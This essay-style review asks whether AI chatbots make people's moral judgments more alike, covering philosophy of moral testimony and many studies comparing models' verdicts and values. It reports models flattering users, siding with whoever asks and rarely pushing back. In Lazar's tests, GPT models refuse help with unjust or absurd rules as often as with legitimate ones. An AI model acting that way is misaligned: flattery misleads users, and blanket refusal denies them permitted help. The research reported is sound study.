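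In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. They separate differences in how severe judges are overall, differences in which cases each judge treats most severely, and differences between one judge's decisions on different days. All of these can make an outcome depend on luck. On this view, a tool that made officials more consistent would remove an injustice, and calling the result "homogenisation" would hide what the people affected had gained. Tests are needed to show whether AI rulings are more consistent. Consistency also isn't enough by itself, since an office could treat everyone equally harshly.

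Agreement can also be moral progress. For most of recorded history, many societies accepted slavery. Hardly anyone defends it today, and nobody should want the old range of opinion back. Mill accepts this, writing that the well-being of humanity can almost be measured by the number and importance of the truths that people no longer dispute. He considers losing the practice of defending those truths a real loss, but smaller than the benefit of everyone accepting them.

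The history of slavery also supports the other side, because those who condemned it began as a minority. A chatbot trained on the respectable opinion of 1700 would very likely have defended slavery, and the more people trusted it, the harder the abolitionists' task would have been. So the example supports agreement that people reach through argument much more than agreement that they reach because they all consulted the same source.

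A more ambitious case for AI advice is that it could improve people's judgments by their own standards. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, point out that people often fail to follow principles they already hold. Someone who cares about animals may buy eggs that conflict with that concern because of a picture on the box. In the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in India and Zaire led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they caused more illness and death. The same principle about when to restrict people's liberty should have applied to all of them.

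Giubilini and Savulescu's proposed adviser would ask users about their values, gather the relevant facts and recommend whatever best fits those values. It would give the same answer whenever the values, facts and question were the same. A utilitarian and a Catholic could therefore get different advice about the same case, and each would get advice that fits their own outlook better than their unaided decision would have. If the advice seemed wrong, users could reconsider either the advice or the principle that led to it. In Giubilini and Savulescu's example, a utilitarian who is told to give away most of her income might give a third of it instead, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian.

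Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal would preserve differences between moral outlooks, but probably not all the differences within them. If Catholic experts program the Catholic version, as Giubilini and Savulescu suggest they could, two Catholics who would have disagreed about a hard case may get the same answer. A panel of experts would also set basic limits for every version, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. Ordinary chatbots, unlike the proposed adviser, answer most people without first asking what they value. Vicario and colleagues found that, in almost every language, one model condemned claiming benefits one isn't entitled to, which suggests that such a chatbot can apply a standard of its own rather than the user's.

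### Whether a defence built on hiring covers moral judgment

Hedden and Raghavan defend monoculture against three objections: that it shuts the same people out everywhere, that it gives people the wrong degree of control over their prospects, and that it makes poor use of information. They reject the first two and accept part of the third.

Even if the number of jobs is fixed, whether a shared algorithm is more likely than separate ones to exclude a whole racial group depends on the biases one assumes. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, one biased algorithm could put every member of the group in the bottom ten, and 90 separate algorithms are much less likely to all do so. But when firms use different algorithms, a candidate can miss out without being near the bottom of any list. Someone whom all 90 firms rank second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. A shared algorithm is therefore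 more dangerous if every available algorithm puts some group last, and safer if none does.

Another version of the objection is that using different algorithms at least gives more people a chance. The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job candidates don't have equal claims, because some are better qualified.

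Hedden and Raghavan consider two opposing complaints about control. The first is that a rejected candidate can't improve an application and try elsewhere if every firm relies on the same score. They answer that a decent algorithm responds to things people can change, such as their education, and that using many algorithms favours people who send more applications, which is easier for the wealthy. The second complaint is that a single algorithm gives everyone one target to game. They answer that candidates can also game the algorithm of one chosen firm, and that an algorithm that averages many measures is harder to fool. They conclude that monoculture mostly changes whose efforts succeed.

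These arguments apply unevenly to moral judgment. The reply about exclusion applies least well, because debt relief, unlike jobs, has no fixed supply. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this limit using the example of film awards. Every awards show can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would exclude more people. They expect competition to help, since nobody would watch a second show with the same winners. But courts and benefits offices don't lose people to competitors when they make the same decisions. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice, where many of the gravest moral decisions are made, to future work.

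Monoculture is easier to defend as fair in moral cases than in hiring. Two families in the same hardship have equal claims to debt relief. Because an office can forgive both debts, it doesn't need a lottery to choose between them, and fairness requires it to give both the same answer.

The points about control also apply fairly well here. A family that can pay a lawyer may be able to appeal until it finds a sympathetic judge, and a common standard would reduce that advantage. But a common standard would also make it easier for applicants to tailor their letters. If every office used the same chatbot, applicants could ask it which hardship letter it rated most persuasive.

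The argument about information may not apply to moral disagreement. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of hiring, with 1,000 candidates, a single ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates did best. Separate rankings came close behind, and one ordinary shared ranking did worse. Averaging works there because each estimate is a candidate's true quality plus a random error, and the errors tend to cancel out. But if one officer thinks that rules come first and another thinks that welfare does, they may not be making random errors about the same quantity. Averaging their views could produce a compromise that neither can defend, and it would lose the reasons that Mill wanted people to hear.

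### Deferring to an adviser

If chatbots disagreed with each other as much as people do, relying on them would homogenise moral opinion much less. Many philosophers would still find something wrong with adopting a moral view simply because an adviser holds it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Relying on the map seems reasonable, and the puzzle is why relying on the moral app seems different.

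In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) describes the loss as one of understanding. Her main concern is pure moral testimony, which is a verdict given without reasons. It can give a person knowledge, but someone who understands why an act is wrong can also explain it in their own words and work out what follows in a similar case. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells an officer to forgive a family's debt but doesn't give the reason, which is that the family didn't know it was being overpaid. The officer can't tell what to do about the next family, which suspected the mistake and kept quiet. Hills argues that people usually have to develop understanding through practice because it consists of abilities.

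She also thinks the action itself loses some of its worth. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Howell thinks the problem lies instead in the person's character. Someone who takes a moral view on trust may lack the feelings and motives that normally go with it, and the view may not fit with their other beliefs. Hills replies that this can also happen with views people form for themselves, and that trusting a reliable adviser could be a first step towards a better character.

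The obvious defence of deferring to a chatbot is that people already defer to each other. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, gives the example of a couple who wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. They have an interest in the answer, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. In another example, a girl asks a friend whether her classmates' pranks have become bullying, because she knows that she makes excuses for people she likes. Other people may be better at noticing unfairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays, and we can learn by following their judgment.

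Sliwa thinks the cases of moral deference that seem disturbing have some other fault. A man who phones a friend to ask whether to ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know. Trusting a friend's verdict on eating meat is unwise because the question is so controversial that nobody can be relied on to have the right answer. Hills accepts part of this defence. She thinks deference is usually less than ideal, but that people with poor judgment may do better to follow someone else's.

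Sliwa's reasons for trusting a friend don't all apply to a chatbot. The couple's friend is useful because she has no stake in their wedding budget, whereas a sycophantic model tends to side with whoever is asking. On controversial questions, Sliwa's argument counts against trusting a chatbot as much as against trusting a friend. But chatbots usually give reasons with their verdicts, and Hills has no objection to people who weigh an adviser's reasons and then decide. Experiments have to establish how often users do that rather than just adopting the verdict. People who defer to their friends may understand no more than the many who defer to the same chatbot, but they have different friends, so their views remain more varied.

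### The variety each side would keep

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Neither side defends a judge who would decide the same case differently on different days. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein object only to unwanted variation, which leaves people free to argue about what the rules should be. Mill wants somebody to be able to answer objections to settled views, but he doesn't want to reopen every settled question. On open questions, he would especially encourage whichever side is in the minority. Giubilini and Savulescu would keep differences in people's basic values, within limits, and remove those that come from carelessness or missing facts. Vallor wants people to stay in the habit of making moral decisions themselves, whether or not they end up agreeing.

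Consistency and variety conflict in hard cases that the rules don't settle. If two officers disagree about what compassion requires, one may forgive a debt while the other reclaims an identical one. This treats two families unequally, as a defender of consistency would object, but the disagreement could also show that the rule needs changing. It helps only if someone compares the two decisions and asks for the reasons.

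Some appeal courts give both sides much of what they want by making outcomes more uniform while keeping the arguments varied. They issue one binding judgment, which lower courts apply to everyone, and judges who disagree publish dissents that a later court can take up. A benefits office could do something similar by adopting a common standard for hardship and recording the objections of officers who think it wrong, provided those officers still work through some cases before they see a chatbot's answer.

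## Tests of how alike AI moral judgments are

An office could expose its officers to a range of views by letting each consult a different chatbot, but only if the chatbots disagreed. Several research groups have tested whether they do by putting the same moral questions to many models. Some report that the models are nearly uniform, while others find large differences between rival companies' models. These findings conflict largely because the groups measured different things, and models can agree about which considerations matter yet reach different verdicts.

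### Verdicts and values in everyday dilemmas

The most detailed comparison with people's judgments is *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). It uses posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate degree, and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Because models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each post in neutral language and discarded every post that the model could still identify as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

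Ten models then judged each dilemma "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and gave a short reason, as many times as there were human judgments. The researchers measured the distance between a model and people as

| share of people answering "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that are "acceptable" |

If 16 of 32 people approve of an act and the model approves in 27 of its 32 runs, the distance between their approval rates is 0.84 − 0.50 = 0.34. OpenAI's models averaged this distance on the most divisive dilemmas, where it can hardly exceed 0.5. The models matched people well only where nearly everyone agreed. On divisive dilemmas, they tended to repeat one verdict, usually "acceptable".

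Russo and colleagues also tested a mixture of the ten models, drawing each answer from a randomly chosen model. If the models had disagreed with one another as much as people do, the mixture would have come close to the human split. Its average distance from that split was 0.22, hardly better than the 0.23 of the best single model, OpenAI's o1. On the most divisive dilemmas the distance was about 0.30, so where people split evenly, the mixture typically split about 80 to 20. This is good evidence that models from different companies lean the same way. The test may overstate the gap between models and people, because the commenters read the original posts while the models read retellings, which could have lost the details that people disagreed about.

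The reasons differed even more. The researchers used an AI classifier to identify the values mentioned in each reason and group them into 60 categories, such as honesty and autonomy. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Nine values were on both lists, but the models' mentions were much more concentrated on these common values. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

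A second measure, entropy, takes in the whole list of values rather than the top ten. If p is the share of mentions that a value receives and K is the number of values, normalised entropy is

−Σ p log p ÷ log K

The score is 0 if one value gets every mention and 1 if all values get equal shares. With only four values, shares of 25% each would score 1, shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% would score 0.68, and shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% would score 0.42.

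On this measure, people averaged 0.57 per dilemma and models 0.46, and the gap was wider on ambiguous dilemmas. If K is 60, ten equally popular values would produce the people's score, and six or seven would produce the models' score. The difference is real but smaller than the top-ten figures suggest, probably because people use different values for different dilemmas, while models reuse the same few. Prompting models with values sampled from people's reasons narrowed the gap.

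### Arguments about public questions

Models' answers seem to vary even less when the task is to argue a case. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays by people, taken from 195 debates in the *New York Times*, with responses to the same debate questions from leading OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax models. An argument counted as unique if no other writer in the same group, human or AI, made substantially the same one in that debate. By this test, 65.3% of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

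One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued the same. Others wrote that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, or that purification rituals are really a search for the sacred.

The pattern held for longer essays from the *Boston Review*, where 78.6% of people's main arguments were unique and 18.4% of the models' were. Even among essays that defended the same main argument, 41.0% of people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

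These figures probably exaggerate the difference. Editors who commission a debate look for contributors who will say different things, so the writers were more varied than a random group of the same size. The *New York Times* comparison also used only each model's most typical argument, which removes any variety between runs. Many of the debates were about policy or culture rather than morality. Even so, 3.4% is so low that these features are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

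When the researchers told each model to write a set of essays whose central claims differed as much as possible, the unique share rose to between 45% for OpenAI's model and 82% for Google's. But a typical model produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. The five models together produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. So a chatbot can play Mill's devil's advocate, but it will be better at supplying familiar objections than ones only an unusual person would think of.

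### One moral profile or several

Other researchers have looked for an overall moral profile. Many use Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, which traces moral judgments to basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In surveys, American liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the concerns more evenly.

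In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to help write 1,079 dilemmas. Each dilemma offered six courses of action, one for each moral concern. Models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families all chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity. The researchers call this a "universal LLM moral profile" and say it roughly matches the morality of rich Western countries. However, GPT-4o also wrote the options, and it represented care better than sanctity. No people answered the same dilemmas, so some of the models' preference for care may come from better-written options.

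A similar uniformity appears in *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which used 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. Each dilemma had two options, and GPT-4o named the main value behind each option. In a choice between moving to a city and staying in a small town, for example, the values were fulfilment and stability. The researchers then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose between the options, and counted how often each kind of value won.

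In all three models, values to do with kindness and connection won least often, and values to do with exploration and growth beat them in every forum. The models also adjusted to context in the same way, giving security more weight in a women's advice forum than in a careers forum. But Chen and colleagues did not record what people would have chosen. The forums' users might also favour growth over connection, and the models would then be reflecting a common preference rather than imposing one. Similar averages also do not show that the models made the same choice in any particular dilemma.

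The main evidence against a single profile comes from Kirgis, who had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). A sample of Americans had already rated the same descriptions, one of which has an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Models from the same company gave similar ratings, but ratings differed between companies. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty. Only the models from Meta and xAI, which makes Grok, judged breaches of mere social convention at least as harshly as the Americans did.

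But the average model in this study was also stricter than people about care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about loyalty, authority and sanctity. Although the companies' models started from different positions, most companies' larger and newer models differed from people even more in these same ways.

These results are compatible with a universal profile because a forced choice shows only which concern a model ranks first. Suppose one model rates cruelty 3.5 and disloyalty 1, and another rates them 3 and 2.5. Both will choose care over loyalty whenever they have to pick, so they look identical in a test like that of Jotautaitė and colleagues. They would still give an employee very different advice about joking with competitors.

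The gap between companies looks widest in Philosophy Bench, Benedict Brady's 2026 set of 100 scenarios. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that Claude models from the 4.5 generation onwards were the most deontological, or duty-based. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of the requests that would have broken a duty-based principle. Grok 4.2 was classed as the most consequentialist, meaning that it went by outcomes, and it carried out requests that other models refused. OpenAI's GPT-5 models largely avoided moral language and went by what the user wanted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed most when its instructions favoured one way of judging.

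Philosophy Bench scores what models do in response to users' requests, which is not quite the same as what they judge to be right. Grok did little moral reasoning about the requests, according to The Decoder, so its score may reflect obedience more than concern for outcomes. Three models from the tested companies did the scoring, by majority vote.

The philosopher Seth Lazar found a similar pattern when his group asked models for help getting round rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd. Lazar reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be followed, while Grok rarely refused. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the cases apart. An officer trying to get round a rule that would ruin a family might therefore get help from one chatbot and a refusal from another.

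### Shared reasons and different verdicts

Suppose two chatbots advise the manager whose worker missed shifts to nurse a parent. Both score compassion for the worker at 60 and fairness to the colleagues who covered for her at 40. The first chatbot recommends an exception to the attendance rule whenever compassion leads by at least 10 points, so it recommends keeping the worker. The second requires a lead of 30, so it recommends dismissing her, even though it gave the same reasons the same weight.

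The results in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) fit this explanation. Sauter and Schirmer gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed one detail, by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or turning the strangers into the user's family. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were stricter to begin with moved about as far as more lenient ones.

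The models' shared response differed somewhat from people's. In a small survey of 132 people, changing strangers to family members had the largest effect, about 12 points, and spelling out the benefits had the smallest, about 8. Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and family ties.

Models can differ greatly in how readily they blame people. MINT Research's review of the field, *Language Model Moral Competence*, describes a study in which Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven models over 10,000 Reddit dilemmas. Llama 2 blamed the person asking in 79.2% of cases, whereas Claude Haiku cleared that person in 86.9%. At those rates, the two models could have agreed on the verdict in at most about 34% of cases, however similar their reasons. Those models date from 2023 and 2024. The ten models that Russo and colleagues tested,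 mostly newer, leaned towards approval.

The seven models together came close to the human consensus, apparently because the harsh and lenient ones cancelled out. The mixture of ten models described earlier did less well, but it faced a harder test because it had to match the proportion of people on each side of a divisive dilemma, not just the majority verdict.

If this account is right, letting officers choose their own chatbots would preserve more of their disagreement about outcomes than of the variety in their reasons. Two officers might still disagree about whether to forgive a debt, but both would probably argue in terms of autonomy and care.

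### How far answers depend on wording

People judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias. In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung and colleagues found that this bias is stronger in language models than in people. They compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Where rules conflicted with the greater good, the models usually preferred inaction, and a second study with 490 people confirmed this preference. Except for GPT-4o, the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, so rephrasing it could reverse the advice.

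Asking each question twice, with the outcomes of intervening and not intervening swapped, can separate a preference for inaction from a preference about outcomes. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend will put the deer down only if told to. In the other, the friend is about to do it and will stop only if told to. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes, go ahead" to the first and "no, don't stop" to the second. Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first case and die in the second, so they are consistent only in not intervening.

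Over 218 such pairs, the share of double refusals ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. GPT-4o-mini was at 45%. The average was 30%, but Lee and colleagues had chosen dilemmas likely to bring the bias out, and on a random selection the average was 17%. Within each family, the larger model showed less of the bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite fault in 23% of pairs, recommending intervention both times. An exaggerated preference for inaction is therefore common among models, but its size varies too much for it to count as a shared moral view.

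A bias towards answering "no" would matter in a benefits office, where somebody has already decided what happens by default. If an officer asks whether to start reclaiming an overpayment, a chatbot with this bias will tend to say no. It will also tend to say no if the computer has already started reclaiming the money and the officer asks whether to stop. Two families with the same debt would then be treated differently, depending on whether the office's software had already started to reclaim it.

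The form of a question also affects which values a model appears to hold. When Jotautaitė and colleagues offered GPT-4o all six actions together, it rarely chose the one based on sanctity. When they presented that action alone and asked whether to follow it, the model answered yes fairly often. MINT Research cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which leading models gave the same answer only 60% to 80% of the time when a dilemma was reworded. Swapping the order of the two options had less effect in the study by Chen and colleagues, leaving about 92.5% of choices unchanged.

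This instability complicates measurement, since two models may seem to disagree only because they respond differently to a phrase. It also means people who consult the same chatbot about the same problem will sometimes get different verdicts, which slows homogenisation, but only by adding what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call noise.

### Models that deliberate in groups

Developers sometimes have several copies of a model discuss a problem before answering. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion changes moral judgments. Six models rated how acceptable it would be to harm one person to benefit others, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion in groups of two or three copies.

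Every model was more willing to accept direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, when it discussed the dilemma in a group than when it answered alone, although GPT-4.1 showed a clear change only in groups of three. Across the models, the odds of a higher approval rating were about 1.8 times as great in a group. Discussion made no clear difference when the harm was indirect, such as by flipping a switch.

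Groups of people move in the same direction as the models, but apparently for a different reason. Earlier research attributes the change in people to greater attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found less attention to moral rules in some models and more equal concern for strangers and friends in others.

The experiment by Keshmirian and colleagues examined how discussion shifted moral judgments, not how much it narrowed their range, which was already small because each group consisted of copies of one model. Still, the results count against the idea that a model can supply its own second opinion. When copies discussed a case, their judgments shifted together in a direction that a test of the single model would not have predicted. They did not act as independent judges who might catch each other's mistakes. The experiment did not mix different models in one group, which would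 be a fairer comparison with a panel of judges.

### Other languages and cultures

Vicario and colleagues put survey questions to GPT-4o-mini in many languages to test whether a chatbot used worldwide could preserve moral variety by giving, for example, Nigerian answers in Hausa and Japanese answers in Japanese. The model's answers changed with the language, but they did not reflect the judgments of the countries where each language is spoken. They were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the answers in nearly every language stayed within the range typical of rich Western countries. As a result, Western and non-Western countries looked much more alike in the model's answers than in the surveys.

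The method itself causes part of the narrowing. The researchers asked the model the questions in Spanish for Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru alike, so it could not reproduce any differences among those countries. The same limit applies in real use when a chatbot has no information about the user's country except their language.

Asking models to answer as members of a particular culture did not reliably change their moral judgments. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) asked six models to answer a 36-item moral questionnaire from the perspective of 19 cultures, with 50 runs for each. Mistral 7B's answers differed significantly across cultures on only 2 items, Llama 3.1 8B's on 21, and those of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 7B on 34. Qwen 2.5 7B also came closest to people's actual answers, closer than a version about ten times its size, so larger models do not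 necessarily do better.

*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a group including the psychologist Mohammad Atari asked models to predict other people's values rather than state their own, then compared the predictions with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The models, which included GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Gemini, overestimated how much people in Western countries care about morality and underestimated it elsewhere. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The group then surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language and prompted the models in the local languages, but the models still underestimated moral concern in non-Western populations.

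These three studies tested different abilities, and none found that using a particular language or naming a country reliably leads models to reflect local morality. An earlier test with driving dilemmas, *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), found that models' preferences varied between languages and often differed from people's, sometimes very strongly. Some of the variation between languages may come from a model's poor grasp of a language rather than from cultural differences. MINT Research describes research in which two older models did no better than chance on a test of moral reasoning in Hindi.

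The source of a model's training text may affect its moral judgments more than the language of the question does. The same review cites Liu and colleagues, who found that models trained mainly on English stressed personal autonomy, while models trained mainly on Chinese stressed family and social cohesion. If that holds for current models, the spread of Chinese models could add some variety that translating the question does not.

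### How old the tested models are

Companies replace their models within months, so the results above describe different generations. The table gives the approximate release dates.

| Study | Models tested | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Claude 3 | 2023–2024 |
| Münker | Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models | 2023–2024 |
| Atari's group, in Dolan | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, Llama, Gemini Pro | 2023–2024 |
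| Vicario and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 2024 |
| Jotautaitė and colleagues | GPT, Claude, Llama 3 and Gemini models | mostly 2024 |
| Russo and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, o1, o3-mini, Claude 3 and 3.5, four others | 2024–early 2025 |
| Kirgis | 21, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2023–2025 |
| Keshmirian and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ, Qwen 2.5 and 3 | 2024–2025 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2024–2025 |
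| Sauter and Schirmer | 22, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2023–2025 |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3, Qwen 3.5 | 2024–2026 |
| Kim and colleagues | leading models of five companies | 2025–2026 |
| Philosophy Bench, in The Decoder | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 family, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 | 2025–2026 |

None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Even Lee and colleagues, who published in October 2026, used mostly models from 2024 and 2025. The older results may not apply to newer models, and models have not all changed in the same way. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from most companies followed rules more strictly than older ones. They also found that newer open models, which anyone can download, reacted more to context than their predecessors, while newer closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic reacted less.

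The two studies that tested the newest models had the most extreme results. In one, the models gave nearly identical arguments, while in the other they acted in opposite ways. These results are at least consistent with models sharing the same reasons but differing in when they act on them.

### Why models might converge

One proposed cause of this similarity is that companies train their models on much the same, mostly Western text. Jotautaitė and colleagues think models absorb a common morality from this text without anybody intending it. This would explain why models from five companies produce the same arguments, and why Chinese and English training text seem to lead to different values. It does not explain why companies that use similar text build models as different as Claude and Grok.

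The next stage, training on human raters' preferences, could make models more or less alike. It will make them more alike if raters everywhere like balanced, inoffensive answers. Atari suggests to Dolan that making chatbots polite and safe may add to their cultural bias, and the raters are often Western. Kim and colleagues found that what they call human-preference evaluators favoured common arguments over rare ones, and AI essays over human ones. Training a model to satisfy such evaluators would push it towards the arguments other models already make.

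Later training also seems to give a model steadier preferences. In one of Lazar's tests, a model that had completed only the first stage of training scored 10% for the coherence of its preferences, while the best finished models scored 70% to 80%. Lazar's explanation is that the first stage leaves a jumble of possible characters, and later training brings one forward. If so, the range of moral outlooks comes from the training text, and the company narrows it through its later choices.

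Written principles are the most likely reason for differences between companies' models. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to hold standards of honesty "substantially higher" than ordinary human ones, and honesty is where Claude diverged most from other models in Philosophy Bench. Lazar traces the GPT models' indiscriminate refusals to OpenAI's written specification, in which he believes OpenAI tells them to defer to rules. The link is plausible but unproven. Claude's 4.5 generation, the first that The Decoder describes as strongly deontological, came out in 2025, before Anthropic published the new constitution. However, Anthropic had already been training Claude on written principles for years.

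Kirgis found that models cluster by company, which fits an explanation based on later training, but says the study cannot identify the cause. A better test would give the same dilemmas to several companies' models before and after each stage of training, which none of the comparisons between companies described here did. Knowing the cause would affect what anyone could do about convergence. A company can rewrite its principles in a few weeks, and rivals can choose different ones, but if a new company trains on the same text, its model will probably start with the same reasons as everyone else's.

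## What records of real conversations show

Records of real conversations show how chatbots respond to users who describe their quarrels from their own side and often make clear which answer they hope for. Laboratory tests instead put the same question to every model in the same words.

### How often people ask for moral advice

Moral questions are hard to count because people rarely label them as moral. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. About 639,000 remained after filtering for unique users, and in 6% of those the user asked what to do in their own life. Three-quarters of these requests concerned health, careers, relationships or money. Ethics was one of five smaller categories that made up the rest, so it accounted for less than 1.5% of the 639,000. But Anthropic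 classified each conversation only by its most prominent topic. Someone asking whether to move a confused father into a care home against his wishes would probably count under health or relationships, so the true share of moral questions must be higher.

ChatGPT has far more users, and they use it in similar ways. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total, and that practical guidance was one of the three most common topics. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but that is still a lot of messages for a service with 700 million weekly users, the figure given in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Work-related messages on consumer accounts kept declining until at least December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost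 ads* (2026).

Personal advice can make up a small share of conversations even if many people ask for it. If someone starts ten conversations a day and asks for personal advice twice a week, only about 3% of their conversations are requests for advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a survey of 121 people in which 45% said they asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and only 12% said they never did. Most of them were frequent chatbot users, so the general population probably asks less often.

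### The values in Claude's answers

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic examined which values Claude appeals to in its answers. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and used a model to remove those in which Claude's answers were mainly factual. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each of the remaining 308,210 "subjective" conversations and listed the values that seemed to guide the answers, including values Claude never stated. For example, if a user complained about being in the wrong role at work and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the answer could count as valuing "personal agency". Human reviewers checked 80 conversations and accepted the listed values in 98.8% of cases.

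The researchers found 3,307 different values, including "filial piety" and "architectural clarity", but three-quarters of them each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. Five values (helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness) made up nearly 24% of all mentions, and most of those describe good service more than morality. Users' values were less concentrated, but the two distributions are not strictly comparable, because the researchers included values that Claude only implied but, for privacy reasons, counted only the values that users stated outright.

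They also classified how Claude responded to the user's values. In 35.7% of the conversations, the user expressed none. The table covers the rest. Its last column shows how often Claude and the user expressed the same value, which Huang and colleagues call mirroring.

| Claude's response | Share of all subjective conversations | Share of those with user values to respond to | Same value on both sides |
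|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% | 20.1% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% | 20.1% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 15% | 0.0% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% | 15.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% | 9.2% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% | 1.2% |

When users expressed values, Claude supported them about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve. The 3% of cases with strong resistance mostly involved users trying to obtain harmful, explicit or unethical material, not moral debates, and any refusal counted as strong resistance. The support figures are also flawed, because the classifier often recorded strong support when a user had only asked for persuasive writing, such as a social media post.

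Mirroring is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Claude mirrored professionalism more reliably than any other value, but two people can both value it and still disagree about whether to dismiss an employee. The data do not record who raised a value first, so in some cases the user may have been echoing Claude.

An older model, Claude 3 Opus, strongly resisted users in 9.5% of conversations. People used it for different things than the newer models, so the figure may not reflect a more independent character. In creative writing alone, it resisted slightly less often than the newer models did.

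### The hypothesis that advice hardens differences

A model that supports most of what its users value might make their moral views less alike. It would leave a strict manager surer that rules must be followed and a lenient one surer that compassion comes first. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice conversations. The company acknowledged that, with so little resistance, these conversations risk "deepening and entrenching" whatever perspective the user starts with.

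Mirroring alone would leave the spread of views unchanged, as the equation for advice showed. Differences harden only if people also become more certain, more extreme or less willing to compromise.

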